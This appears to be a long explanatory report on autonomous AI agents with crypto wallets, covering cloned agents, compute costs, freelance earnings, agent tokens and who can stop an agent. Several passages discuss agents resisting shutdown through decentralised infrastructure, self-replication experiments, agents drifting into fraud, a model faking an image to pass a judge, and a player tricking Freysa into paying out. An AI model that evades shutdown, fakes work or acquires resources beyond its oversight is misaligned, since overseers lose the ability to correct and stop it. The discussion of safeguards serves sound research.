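GitHub's list of proposed ERCs shows that Ruderman submitted ERC-8181 on 2 March 2026. In a demonstration, Kieran Cyan, an AI agent and the proposal's first author, recorded a hash of its own memory. Cyan and Ruderman say that the agent chose when to do so without human involvement. According to Antoine, the key could only record memory, so the demonstration did not test whether an agent can manage its own money or permissions.

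### One agent on two machines

Cyan and Ruderman argue that an agent's identity lies in its accumulated memories, relationships and work, while ERC-8004 ties identity to the token. The two views lead to different conclusions when somebody copies an agent. Every move risks leaving two copies, because moving an agent means starting a copy on the new machine and stopping the original, which may keep running.

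Suppose an agent with 10 ETH moves from a machine in Oslo to one in Lima, and the Oslo host never shuts down the original. Both copies have the same program, memory and private key. A TEE doesn't prevent this, because dstack's key service would give both machines the same keys. *Agents deserve real identity*, a page about agents on Ritual's blockchain, describes a similar problem. If a system derives keys from an owner's address, two agents with the same owner get identical keys unless the system adds a number to tell them apart.

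The account's next transaction is number 58. The Oslo copy signs a payment of 6 ETH to a hosting company under that number, and the Lima copy signs one of 7 ETH to a data seller. Both signatures are valid. If a validator includes the Oslo payment first, the network rejects the Lima payment because number 58 is already taken. The Lima copy can try again with number 59, but the account has less than 4 ETH left, which is too little for the payment. The ledger stops the copies from overspending, but the order of their payments doesn't show which copy is the original.

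Messages outside the blockchain don't even have this protection. If each copy sells exclusive rights to the same report to a different customer, both customers have a valid signature from the same agent.

The copies' memories now begin to differ. The ERC-8181 function for recording memory doesn't require the previous hash, so the public record could alternate between Oslo's memory and Lima's. Suzuki's design allows only one history, so it would reject whichever copy fell behind. But it doesn't ensure that only one copy is running, because the copy that fell behind could load the latest state, and the two could then take turns adding to the same history.

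**One copy changes its model.** The Lima copy switches to a cheaper language model and starts giving worse advice, but its address and signatures look the same as before. An AI developer pointed out in the forum discussion of *ERC-8004* that an agent's signature doesn't cover its language model. A TEE's quote would reveal the change if its measurements included the model's file, but probably not if the agent called a hosted model and the provider replaced it.

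Someone who identifies the agent with its weights would now pick the Oslo copy. But suppose its host also restores last month's notes. The Oslo copy then has the original model and an old memory, while the Lima copy has a new model and an up-to-date memory. By Cyan and Ruderman's standard, the Lima copy has the better claim. The key doesn't help to choose between them, because both copies have it.

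**The key is replaced.** The deployer discovers the second copy and decides to keep the one in Oslo. What he can do depends on the system:

- With an ordinary wallet, the Oslo copy has to move the money to a new address before the Lima copy does.
- Under the first version of ERC-8004, either copy could replace the agent's address with a new one of its own and lock the other out.
- Under the later version, the token's holder decides. If that is the deployer, he registers a new wallet for the Oslo copy. If the copies' shared key holds the token, they are racing again.
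- Under ERC-8181, an executor with the right permission can remove the old key. The nominee may not be able to help even if the Oslo copy crashes, because signs of life from Lima would keep the recovery period from running out.

Suppose the Oslo copy gets the new key and the deployer announces the change. Customers who check signatures will now deal only with the Oslo copy, even though the Lima copy's program, model and memories have not changed. The Lima copy can still sign with the old key. Because a signature contains no reliable date, it could sign a promise today and claim to have made it last week, unless customers insist on a blockchain record of when it was signed.

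Two running copies held the old key, and the new key belongs to a copy that has never used it. If the agent survived the change of key, its identity did not depend on the key. Memory doesn't determine which copy is the same agent either, since both remember everything up to the move.

People could adopt a convention. *ERC-8170*, a rival proposal in which agents hold their own keys, would record which agent each clone came from. Antoine explains that a sale under this proposal creates a child with a copy of the parent's memory, and the parent keeps the original. This gives a clear answer for copies made through the system, but the Oslo host never registered anything. In the forum discussion of *ERC-6551*, a developer describes a version in which the buyer gets the token's account and credentials, but the old agent keeps its key and can attach itself to another token. The buyer would then have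 the credentials without the agent that earned them.

A deployer running several copies of an agent can avoid much of the confusion by giving each copy its own key to a shared smart-contract account. A signature would then show which copy's key made it, and the deployer could cancel one copy's key without affecting the others. Counting copies for legal purposes would need a separate rule, because an agent can have several keys or share one with other agents.

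## Can an agent earn enough to pay for its own computing?

An agent that reaches a new machine with its key and memory intact still has to pay for the machine. So far, the deployer has nearly always paid. Software can already do much of the spending, but there is far less evidence that it can earn the money.

### Renting a stranger's machine

A person who rents a server from Amazon opens an account and gives a card number. On a decentralised compute market such as Akash, an agent can use its wallet instead. The details differ between markets, but a lease goes roughly like this:

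1. The agent publishes an offer to rent, for example four processor cores and 16 GB of memory inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), for at most 20 cents an hour.
2. Owners of suitable machines bid. Suppose the lowest bid is 14 cents.
3. The agent pays a deposit of, say, $20 into an account that the market's software controls. Some markets take the deposit before the bidding starts.
4. The agent accepts a bid. This creates a lease on the blockchain, and the agent sends its program to the machine.
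5. While the lease runs, the owner has to provide some proof of service.
6. The market's software pays the owner from the deposit, a little at a time. At 14 cents an hour, $20 lasts about six days, and the lease ends when the money runs out.

The lowest bidder may have a cheap device for reading keys out of memory, so an agent with a lot of money in its wallet has reason to pay more for a host it can check.

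Proof of service is the weakest part, because nothing on a blockchain shows whether a machine in somebody's garage is switched on. A TEE's quote shows which program started on which chip, but not that the machine stayed on or ran at the promised speed. A market can send machines test jobs and fine the owners of those that fail. Paying in small instalments also helps, because a customer who notices an outage can close the lease and recover the rest of the deposit. But an agent with only one machine can't notice the outage, because it has stopped too. Unless the market detects the problem or a person steps in, the owner could keep collecting rent while the machine is down.

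### Paying by the request

An agent also needs to buy small things, such as one web search or one answer from a model. HTTP, the protocol behind the web, has had a code for "Payment Required", number 402, since the 1990s, but few websites used it. In 2025, Coinbase launched x402, a standard that uses this code.

Suppose a data service charges one cent for a search. The agent's program requests the search, and the server replies with code 402, the price and an address to pay. The agent's wallet signs an authorisation for that one payment, and the program repeats the request with the authorisation attached. The server checks the signature, has the payment recorded on the blockchain, and returns the results. Docs.rs' *tempo-x402-node 2.0.2* describes an implementation in which a component called a facilitator settles the payment, and everything after the signature takes a single request and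 response.

The agent needs no account with the seller, but a server that takes the cent and returns rubbish keeps the cent.

These payments are usually in a stablecoin, a token whose issuer promises to redeem it for a dollar. The companies that issue the main dollar stablecoins can freeze the tokens at any address. An agent with bills in dollars has good reason to keep its savings in stablecoins, but the issuer can then stop it from spending them. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write in *Self-Sovereign Agent* that nobody can disable a cryptographic wallet at the protocol level, which is true of a wallet that holds only ether.

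Some model providers accept cryptocurrency, including OpenRouter, which TEE_HEE used. Many other services still require an account that only a person or a company can open. The big cloud companies generally want a payment card. Freelance sites such as Upwork check their workers' identities, and so do the exchanges that convert cryptocurrency into dollars in a bank account. X can ask for a phone number. An agent would need most of these accounts to find customers and collect payment, so it is easier for an agent to spend money without a human's help than to earn it.

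### The monthly bill

Qu and colleagues give a simple condition for an agent to support itself:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \;\geq\; C_{\text{inf}} + C_{\text{tool}} + C_{\text{cloud}} + C_{\text{tx}} + C_{\text{retry}}$$

$R$ is the agent's revenue over some period, and $\mathbb{E}[R]$ is the average revenue it can expect. The costs, in order, are running the language model, paying for outside tools, renting servers and storage, blockchain fees, and the waste from failed attempts.

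The budget below is for an agent that acts every 30 minutes, as TEE_HEE did, or 1,440 times in a 30-day month. It rents the 14-cent server and calls Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026. Exame's *Anthropic lança Claude Fable e Mythos 5.2 com preço 20% menor* (2026) gives the price as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. If each call sends 10,000 tokens and gets 500 back, the input costs 8 cents and the output 2 cents. The budget also includes $30 for tools, a blockchain fee of 0.27 cents per call (the cost of a short record on Base), and 10% of the model bill for failures.

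A second agent rents eight GPUs at $2 an hour each and runs its own model on them. The prices for the GPUs, the server and the tools are illustrative.

| Cost per 30-day month | Small TEE server and a hosted model | Eight GPUs and its own model |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model | $144 | Included in the rent |
| Tools | $30 | $30 |
| Servers | $101 | $11,520 |
| Blockchain fees | $4 | Under $1 |
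| Failed attempts | $14 | Included in the rent, as lost time |
| Total | $293 | About $11,550 |

The first total depends heavily on how often the agent calls the model. At one call a minute, the model alone would cost $4,320 a month. For the price of the eight GPUs, the agent could make 115,200 calls a month, or one every 22.5 seconds. So renting the GPUs makes sense for an agent that is very busy, sells spare capacity, or wants control of its own weights and will pay nearly 40 times as much for it. An agent that could manage with a 70-billion-parameter model would need only one large GPU, at $1,440 a month.

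Cheaper models also narrow the gap by lowering an agent's costs. Qu and colleagues note that MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports that its M2.5 model costs about a dollar an hour to run in some configurations. At that rate, running it continuously for a 30-day month would cost about $720.

An agent that meets the break-even condition reaches level 2 on the paper's four-level scale. At level 1, a person supplies the accounts, computing and money, and can stop the agent by withdrawing any of them. A level 2 agent covers its own expenses but still depends on one host, who can switch it off no matter how much money the agent has. A level 3 agent can survive the loss of a host by setting up copies of itself elsewhere. A level 4 agent can also revise its own code and methods when prices fall or platforms change their rules, and no longer needs its developer.

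In the paper, each level builds on the one before, but in practice agents can have the later abilities without the earlier ones. An agent funded by a sponsor could rewrite its own code without earning any money. Qu and colleagues accept that fully self-sovereign agents do not exist yet, and blame poor reliability on long tasks and the tendency of self-modifying systems to break things that used to work.

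### Could an agent earn this by working?

The best evidence comes from the Remote Labor Index, a test of whether AI agents can do paid freelance work. It has 240 real projects from 23 fields, worth more than $140,000 in total, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Scale AI, which created the index with the Center for AI Safety, says the median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and was worth $200. One client wanted a 3D model of her engagement ring with a differently cut stone, and another wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. The agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its work with the professional's. Its score is the share of projects on which its work is at least as good.

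The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in 2025. Qu and colleagues cited that figure in April 2026 as a sign that agents struggle to earn a living, but it is now out of date. By July, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 41.3% for the November model, compared with 17.9% for Fable 5.1 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The 41.3% score comes from Anthropic's own table, and a jump this large should be checked independently.

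If it is right, agents are close to breaking even on some freelance work. Suppose clients pay $200 for work that meets the professional standard and nothing for the rest. An attempt by Fable 5.2 is worth $0.413 \times \$200 = \$82.60$ on average. The same calculation gave $5 in 2025.

The result depends on how much computing each attempt uses. In the July tests, the Center for AI Safety capped spending at $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5. At $50 an attempt, an agent would make an average profit of $32.60, so nine attempts a month would just cover the $293 bill. At $150, it would lose an average of $67.40 per attempt and run out of money sooner the more attempts it made.

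The median price may be too pessimistic, because a few expensive projects raise the average to about $583. At that price, an attempt is worth $241 on average, which covers even a $150 computing bill. This assumes that the agent succeeds as often on expensive projects as on cheap ones. The assumption has some support, since the Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on projects that took people longer. The models failed at transcribing music, which is quick for a professional, but took minutes to finish some artwork and code that would take a person hours. An agent that learned which long jobs it was good at could do much better than the average.

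The agent with eight GPUs has already paid for its model's computing, so it would need about 140 attempts a month at $82.60 each, or nearly five a day. Its model would also have to match Fable 5.2, whose weights Anthropic does not publish.

An agent that breaks even on average still needs savings to cover bad months. In the nine-attempt example, it has to average about 3.7 successes a month to cover its costs. If the attempts succeed or fail independently, an agent with that average will succeed three times or fewer, and lose money, in about 45% of months. If its deposit runs out, it loses its server.

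The benchmark also leaves out much of what makes freelancing hard. The agent does not have to find a client, win the job against other bidders, answer questions or pay the platform's commission. A freelancer who failed on 59% of jobs would soon have a terrible rating and no new clients.

Models are poor judges of whether work is good enough to submit, so it is hard for an agent to screen out its own bad work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it to match human verdicts on older models' work, but it then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed only 6.3%. On one architecture job, GPT-5.5 had faked an attractive picture of a bathroom with an image generator, while its actual 3D model was malformed. The judge could have caught this only by opening and inspecting the 3D file, a kind of software use that is difficult for models.

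Tests outside the index are less encouraging. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee. But an agent doesn't need to meet that standard to pay a $293 bill. Qu and colleagues similarly argue that an agent only needs to be profitable at something narrow, and only some of the time.

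They cite one example, a LinkedIn post by Luis Benavides, who wrote that his agent had published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. At that rate, it would earn around $860 a month, nearly three times the small agent's bill. But the claim is Benavides's own and covers a single week. The income works out to about 10 cents a post, and at Fable 5.2's prices, a post of 1,000 tokens costs 4 cents to write, before any research or editing. That margin is thin and would disappear if the platform restricted machine-written blogs.

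An agent that looks for whatever pays best may turn to spam or fraud. Qu and colleagues worry that this could happen even if developers did not intend it, because an agent can try a tactic, see what it earns and refine it. They think alignment training would make this less likely but would not rule it out. This is a good reason not to treat an agent's ability to pay its bills as evidence that it is doing anything useful.

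### What agents have lived on so far

An agent's money may come from customers, donors or speculators. Customers pay for work the agent has done and may buy again. Donors expect nothing in return, and speculators buy the agent's token hoping to resell it at a higher price. The famous agents have relied on donors and speculators.

Truth Terminal's first large sum was a gift of $50,000 in bitcoin from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen in 2024. Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026), in *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, call this a private investment, but Andreessen got no stake in return. Truth Terminal's fortune came later from GOAT, a memecoin, which is a token whose price depends on attention rather than on any business. Somebody else created GOAT, and Truth Terminal promoted it on X.

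Truth Terminal did not have exclusive control of this money. Andy Ayrey, the researcher who built it, looked after the wallet and later set up a non-profit foundation around the project. According to Yu and colleagues, Truth Terminal's treasury (the pool of money held in its name) had lost money overall by February 2026, while GOAT traders as a group were $24.1 million ahead. More than half of those traders had lost money.

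The agents on Spore.fun paid for their computing by issuing their own tokens. This is more like a company selling shares than a worker earning a wage, except that the buyers may get no claim on anything. Token sales can pay for a lot of computing while people are excited, but the agent can't count on selling more after the price collapses. Qu and colleagues note that most agents of this type have no other source of money and that a change in a platform's rules could cut off their income.

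Conway Research's open-source Automaton is a more direct attempt to make an agent live on its earnings. TBPN Digest (2026) reports that its creator, Sigil Wen, presented it in February 2026 as an experiment in whether an AI could pay for its own existence. When started, an automaton creates an Ethereum wallet, then repeatedly thinks, acts and observes the result, according to SourcePulse's *automaton by Conway-Research*. It can rent computing, register domain names, put applications online and edit its own code. The project's GitHub page states that an automaton that cannot pay stops existing.

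The same page includes a command that lets the creator send the agent money, so an automaton that keeps running may be funded by its creator rather than by its own earnings. Its computing comes from Conway Cloud, for which Wen says he has bought more servers. Automaton therefore depends on one company, even if no person approves its individual payments. The page lists no earnings. About three months after the project began, SourcePulse counted 4,524 GitHub stars, which are similar to "likes" and measure programmers' interest, not revenue.

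### The market in agent tokens

Trading is the other obvious job for an agent with a wallet, since traders on a decentralised exchange do not have to identify themselves. Jay Yu and colleagues carried out the largest study of agents that supposedly do this. Yu and Danning Sui work at Pantera Capital, a cryptocurrency investment firm, and Amy Zhao belongs to the blockchain company Ava Labs and to IC3, an academic research group on cryptocurrencies. Despite these ties to the industry, their results mostly reflect badly on it.

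Yu and colleagues began with more than 1,900 projects that a market-data website had labelled as AI. Of these, 1,035 presented themselves as AI systems for investing on a blockchain. From this group, the researchers picked ten large projects of different kinds to examine closely, and they do not claim that the ten are representative.

Only three of the ten actively traded with pooled money. Two followed passive strategies, such as putting deposits wherever they earned the most interest, and the other five gave advice or ran simulations. Four of the ten had public wallet addresses, but Yu and colleagues could not tell whether the agent had made the trades or a person had signed them by hand. The finding that most projects lack clear evidence of autonomous trading rests on these ten projects, and some of them lack evidence because outsiders cannot see it.

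In interviews, the teams behind two popular frameworks also described agents' trading ability as limited. The ElizaOS team said that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight. The team at Virtuals Protocol, where people had launched over 17,000 agents by September 2025, said that few had advanced trading abilities. These statements are more credible because both teams have an interest in promoting their products, though they describe the models of 2025.

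Yu and colleagues studied 11 agent treasuries on Solana and the 925,323 wallets that had held the associated tokens. To calculate each wallet's gain or loss, they compared its balance at the end of each day with the previous day's. They treated an increase as a purchase at that day's price and a decrease as a sale, and matched each sale with the wallet's earliest unsold purchases. Suppose someone buys 100 tokens at $1 and another 100 at $3, then sells 150 at $2. She has made $100 on the first batch and lost $50 on half of the second. If the price then falls to 20 cents, her remaining 50 tokens are down $140, and she has lost $90 overall.

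By the end of February 2026, the holders had together lost $191.7 million by this measure, while the treasuries had gained $34.3 million, most of it unrealized. At the peak, the holders had been ahead by either $2.4 billion or $3.85 billion (the paper gives both figures). About 62% of the wallets had lost money. The top 1% of the winning wallets, a group of 2,590, made 81.4% of the gains.

Most of the total loss comes from one project, Aiccelerate DAO, which had only 9,982 of the 925,323 wallets. Multiplying its average loss by its number of wallets gives about $166 million. Holders in the other ten projects lost around $26 million in total, although two of those groups made money. The total may also be misleading because the method counts free tokens as purchases. Someone who received tokens as a gift at the top of the market would show a huge loss when the price fell, despite having paid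 nothing. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish gifts and transfers from trades, so it's unclear how much of the Aiccelerate loss came from gifts and transfers.

There is better evidence that token prices had little to do with the agents' work. The token of an agent called Axelrod peaked at a market value of $22.7 million, but the agent never managed more than $2,244. The tokens in the study fell by an average of 93% from their highest prices. Solana's own coin fell by 54% from peak to trough over the same period, so buyers would have lost less by holding it instead.

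*The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026) objects that the study measured the market in agent tokens, not how well the agents trade. This is mostly fair. The treasury figures do measure investment results, but a treasury can grow because a person chose its holdings or because admirers sent it tokens. Yu and colleagues cite controlled tests in which most language-model agents failed to beat buying and holding American shares over four months.

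Yu and colleagues want agents to publish signed records that link each decision to a trade, much as VeriTrade does. An agent that claims to pay for its computing from its earnings would also need to show who its customers are and why they paid. The ledger records that $200 arrived, but not whether the sender wanted a logo, liked the agent or hoped to raise the price of its token. A deployer could even send the money himself from a new address and report it as a sale.

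## Does holding its own keys make an agent independent?

If an agent pays its own bills and keeps its private key in a trusted execution environment (TEE) that nobody has broken into, no person can sign for it, so no person can spend its money. Even without the key, seven groups can stop the agent, change it or make its money useless.

| Who | What they can do | Documented case |
|---|---|---|
| Machine operator | Switch the agent off, cut its connection, or restart it from an old copy | None known, though TEE_HEE's developers said they could unplug it |
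| Chip maker | Leave a flaw unfixed, or stop vouching for a chip | Intel and AMD treated the 2025 memory attacks as out of scope |
| Model provider | Withdraw or replace the model | The withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026 |
| Stablecoin issuer | Freeze the tokens at an address, or cancel and reissue them | Tether's freeze of $1.5 billion in October 2026 |
| Storage host | Delete the agent's encrypted memory | None known |
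| Holder of upgrade rights | Change the agent's program, or the network that records its money | Arbitrum's freeze of 30,766 ether in April 2026 |
| Blockchain validators | Delay a transaction; acting together, change the ledger | Ethereum's reversal of the 2016 theft |

### Freezing money without the key

Hackers attacked the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026. Tether, which issues the stablecoin USDT, says that within 30 minutes it froze more than $1.5 billion connected to the attack, according to The Paypers' *Tether freezes USD 1.5 bln in USDT after Binance hack* (2026). The hackers presumably still had the private keys to the frozen addresses. But USDT is a smart contract that keeps a list of balances, and once Tether blocks an address, the contract rejects every transfer from it, even if the signature is valid. Tether can also cancel frozen tokens and issue replacements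 to someone else. It says it has frozen more than 7 billion USDT in total and returned about 1.2 billion this way. These figures come from Tether itself, which has an interest in appearing to act quickly.

Stablecoin issuers cannot freeze ether, but on some networks another body can. On Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum, that body is the Security Council, a committee with emergency powers. In April 2026, somebody stole $292 million from a project called Kelp DAO, and an Arbitrum address linked to the theft held 30,766 ether, worth about $71 million. The council moved this ether to a frozen wallet (The Block, *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit*, 2026), and only a further decision by Arbitrum's governance can release it. The council had information from law enforcement about the thief's identity, and Arbitrum said the move affected no other user (The Defiant,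 *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit*). Qu and colleagues' claim that nobody can disable a wallet at the protocol level is therefore wrong on Arbitrum, even for a wallet that holds only ether.

Ethereum's main network has no such committee. The validator whose turn it is to add a block can leave a transaction out, but the next validator can include it. In late 2022, most new blocks came through intermediaries that left out transactions with Tornado Cash, a mixing service under US sanctions. Those transactions still went through, though some took longer. Most of the network would have to agree to move somebody's ether against their will, as it did after the 2016 theft.

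The operator of the agent's machine can't take the money, but he can shut the agent down or restart it from an old copy. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes how he could also give the restored copy different information. If the agent turned down a deal on Monday, he could restore Sunday's copy, change what it reads and see whether it now accepts. A blockchain record of the agent's state is meant to prevent this, but the paper cites a study which found that developers often connect the blockchain incorrectly. The paper also points out that anyone who relies on a TEE is trusting its maker not to have kept a copy of the private key inside it.

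### How hard is the infrastructure?

Hu and Rong give the most developed account of how an agent might still escape human control. They call the condition "infrastructural sovereignty", meaning that in practice no single party can shut the agent down. A state is sovereign partly because other states and its own institutions recognise it. The agent has no such recognition and depends instead on technology that resists interference. In the terms Hu and Rong borrow from Krasner, it has control without authority. An agent that loses control of its assets therefore has no recognised right to them, whereas a government whose treasury is robbed still has a recognised right to the money.

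Hu and Rong divide the technology into six layers: cables and data centres, the internet's protocols, the blockchain, the market for rented machines, the trusted execution environment (TEE), and the agent itself with its model, memory and keys. Each layer can be more or less "hard", or resistant to interference. Hardness increases when there are more independent machines, when the agent alone controls its keys, when nobody can change the code and rules alone, and when the agent has enough money to keep running without any one provider. The same agent would be hard on Spore.fun's infrastructure and soft on an ordinary cloud server, however capable its model. Hu and Rong rank Truth Terminal well below the Spore.fun agents because X could suspend its account.

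The six layers leave out the stablecoin issuer and the storage host. They also put the model inside the TEE, although most agents call a hosted model. An agent needs all its layers at once, as Hu and Rong acknowledge, so strength in one doesn't make up for weakness in another. X could not have touched Truth Terminal's bitcoin, but it could have cut the agent off from its followers. A single measure of hardness hides such weaknesses, so it is more informative to ask, for each power in the table, whether the agent could carry on if somebody used it.

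Some of Hu and Rong's claims about particular layers are also too strong. They write that a validator who refuses certain transactions breaks the protocol's rules and faces penalties. But on Ethereum, a validator that leaves out a payment loses only the fee, which is why so many blocks could exclude Tornado Cash transactions. They also write that a TEE's maker cannot reach inside it remotely. Even if that is true, the machine's operator can reach inside with a device costing under 50 euros.

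Hu and Rong are more worried that nobody will answer for what the agent does. The cable company carries encrypted traffic that it can't read. The validator processes payments without asking what they are for. The machine's owner can't see inside the TEE, and nobody can sue the agent, because it isn't a legal person. Each party can blame another, and accountability "systematically evaporates". Hu and Rong compare this to the political scientist Dennis Thompson's "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an organisation's decision that no one person deserves the blame.

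This argument is persuasive about blame, but less so about stopping the agent. Hu and Rong argue that regulators have nobody to compel because the machine's owner can't inspect what he is running, but he can still obey an order to switch it off. Tether and Arbitrum didn't have to inspect anybody's program either, because they needed only an address and a reason to act. The main difficulties are finding the right machine and getting people to use powers that they may have no duty to use.

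Hu and Rong see some room for intervention because agents still depend on token markets, machine owners and blockchains, which gives people leverage without direct control of the agent. They also suggest building limits into agents before launch, while that is still possible.

### What a wallet adds

Allen and colleagues' survey lists as a misconception the idea that a wallet makes an agent autonomous by letting it earn, spend and "survive" on its own. The academic consortium IC3 published the survey in June 2026 and revised it in August, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *The synergy between AI and blockchain is overstated* (2026).

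The word "autonomous" causes confusion because it has two meanings. AI researchers use it for a system that acts on what it perceives and learns instead of following fixed rules, while blockchain developers use it for a program that nobody can tamper with, censor or shut down. Allen and colleagues call these *intelligence autonomy* and *execution autonomy*. A coding assistant on a company's server has a good deal of intelligence autonomy but no execution autonomy, because the company can switch it off at any time.

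A wallet doesn't make an agent more intelligent, and the operator can still shut down the server. It does let the agent pay without a person approving each payment, but ordinary payment systems also let software do this. Allen and colleagues see a narrower advantage in blockchains, which can process an agent's payment like anyone else's. This matters most when a bank or payment company would have refused the payment.

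The same survey warns of "Unstoppable Autonomous Agents", which would combine intelligence with resistance to shutdown. Somebody might launch one deliberately, or an ordinary agent might become one by escaping its restrictions and copying itself. This is consistent with the scepticism about wallets, because the resistance to shutdown would come from where the agent runs. On decentralised infrastructure, perhaps no single party would have the authority or ability to switch the agent off, and it would pay its bills from its wallet. Even an agent with a harmless purpose could do damage, because training often fails to capture exactly what developers want, and money and continued operation are useful for almost any goal.

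Allen and colleagues do not name an existing agent of this kind. They cite experiments in which models made working copies of themselves on the same machine, and others in which models completed many of the steps for spreading to outside machines but not the whole process. The latter experiments date from 2025, so they are weak evidence of what current models can do. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows that agents can get past restrictions their developers thought were secure, though it was not self-replication.

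"Unstoppable" is still a strong word for an agent that depends on so many outsiders, including the stablecoin issuers whose freezes the survey mentions. Allen and colleagues treat how to detect and shut down such agents as an open research question, which seems right. Several parties can each hinder an agent, but nobody has shown that they could find a capable one and coordinate quickly enough to stop it.

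### Harms that outlast the agent

Ari Juels, who co-edited the survey, also co-wrote a paper on the harm that agents could do with cryptocurrency. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that is instructed to increase its holdings and does so by setting up a pyramid scheme as a smart contract.

There may be no bank to close the scheme's account, and nobody can remove the contract from the blockchain. Marino and Juels call this danger *autonomy*, though Allen and colleagues' term "execution autonomy" would be clearer. A second danger is *anonymity*. Investigators may be unable to trace the scheme from the address on the ledger to a particular agent, or even to tell that an agent was behind it.

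Marino and Juels call the remaining danger *automaticity*. A contract can pay people automatically once they meet its conditions, so they don't have to trust whoever set it up. An agent could use such a contract to hire criminals, who would otherwise worry about not being paid. It could also buy computing from honest suppliers who don't know their customer is an agent.

The pyramid scheme also shows why an off switch for the agent is not enough, since the contract can keep taking victims' money after the developer shuts the agent down. Safeguards therefore have to account for what the agent might create as well as what it might do.

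The paper argues from examples and reports no experiments, and much of its evidence about misuse comes from crimes committed by people. Marino and Juels also understate what people can do to intervene. They write that accounts on a blockchain can never be frozen, but elsewhere they acknowledge that stablecoin issuers can freeze funds. They propose a safeguard based on that power, in which the issuer would demand evidence of human approval, such as a biometric check in a phone app, before allowing a suspicious payment. They note that the agent might still deceive the person into approving it.

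They also propose testing agents before giving them money, limiting their spending, requiring several signatures, monitoring their accounts, and building off switches into the contracts agents create. An off switch in the pyramid contract would protect the victim on Wednesday, provided somebody other than the agent could use it.

### Is an agent without its own keys a puppet?

Nous Research sees exclusive control as a safeguard against developers who post in their agents' names, but also as a requirement for being an agent. It calls an AI that cannot prove exclusive control of its accounts "just a sophisticated puppet".

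This argument infers what the agent is from what outsiders can know about it. Attestation can help outsiders distinguish a puppet from an agent that acts on its own, but an agent without attestation is not necessarily a puppet. If a developer leaves an agent running for a month without intervening, the agent makes its own choices during that time, even if no one can prove that the developer stayed away.

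Exclusive control also doesn't make something an agent. Suppose a smart contract holds 10 ether and lets Alice withdraw one each January. It has no owner, and nobody can change its code. It controls its money more securely than TEE_HEE did, since it has no key to steal and doesn't depend on a single machine. But it can't decide to withhold the money because Alice is already rich enough, or to send it to Bob because he needs it more.

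A hotel's purchasing manager is in the opposite position. She compares suppliers, negotiates prices and decides to pay extra for better sheets, but the money belongs to the hotel, which can cancel her card, overrule her or dismiss her. She still exercises agency, as the valet did when he chose where to park. So exclusive control is neither necessary nor sufficient for agency. Hu and Rong similarly say that a highly autonomous agent can run on a server its operator can switch off, while a program with rigid rules can be very hard to stop.

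Nous Research could reply that the manager's employer can't edit her mind, whereas a developer can rewrite an agent's memory or swap its model between decisions. This is a better argument, because if the hotel could change the manager's memories overnight so that she preferred sheets from the owner's brother, it would be harder to call the choice hers. But the argument is now about protecting the process that makes the decision, and it no longer depends on who holds the wallet's keys. By this standard, the most important part of TEE_HEE was the least protected, because its developers relied on OpenRouter for every answer from the language model.

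Attestation also doesn't cover the developers' influence before launch. They chose the model and wrote the instructions, and the TEE then kept both unchanged. People don't choose their upbringing either, so this doesn't prove that TEE_HEE lacked agency. But if it had agency after its developers gave up their passwords, it presumably had agency just before that too.

Allen and colleagues describe a TEE as a replacement for a promise to run particular code. A customer who gives an agent confidential documents wants to know that the agent's developer can't read them, and attestation is better evidence of this than the developer's word. But the customer gets this assurance because the program can't change, which restricts the agent as much as the developer.

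Exclusive control can also make a bad decision final. Hu and Rong count Freysa as sovereign over its prize money because people could change its decisions only by persuading it. When a player tricked it into paying out $47,000, nobody could step in.

### What an override costs

A person with the power to step in could have saved Freysa's money, but that power would have made Freysa less independent. How much less depends on what the person can do, when, and whether they can do it alone.

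| Safeguard | Cost to the agent's independence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Timed return of credentials | None before the date, total after it | No help in an emergency before the date |
| Recovery key | High, even if nobody uses it | The holder can misuse it, or a thief can steal it |
| Spending limit | Low, if the limit covers the agent's bills | Controls only what leaves the wallet |
| Named guardians | Moderate; no one person can take over | Slow, and the guardians may collude |

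TEE_HEE's developers could not get its passwords back for seven days, which gave it time for 336 posts. If an early post had been libellous, they could have unplugged the machine but could not have logged in to delete the post. Unplugging it might also have delayed the return of the passwords, because the program had to be running to print them. Returning the passwords after a set time suits a short experiment, but an agent meant to run for years would have to be either unsupervised for years or independent for only a few days.

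A recovery key works in an emergency, but whoever holds it has the final say over everything the agent owns. The agent may run for a year without interference and still not be independent, because the holder could take over at any time. A waiting period reduces this problem. If the holder has to announce a takeover on the blockchain three days in advance, outsiders can object, and the agent's customers can finish their business with it. However, a misbehaving agent could spend the money during those three days unless the announcement freezes the wallet.

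**Spending limits.** The small agent in the earlier budget needs $293 a month, or just under $10 a day. A limit of $15 a day would let it pay its bills while preventing a thief who fooled it from taking more than $450 in a 30-day month. The agent would lose very little independence. But if its costs rose by more than about half, it could not pay them, so somebody may need the power to raise the limit, which is a much smaller power than being able to take the money.

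Allen and colleagues suggest adding a circuit breaker that would suspend the agent's permissions if its spending suddenly sped up. They prefer such automatic limits to relying on an agent's reputation, because a bad reputation comes only after the damage. But neither a spending limit nor this circuit breaker would stop Marino and Juels's pyramid scheme, because the agent would pay only a small fee to create the contract, and after that the money would come in. The limits would also have to cover which contracts the agent can create.

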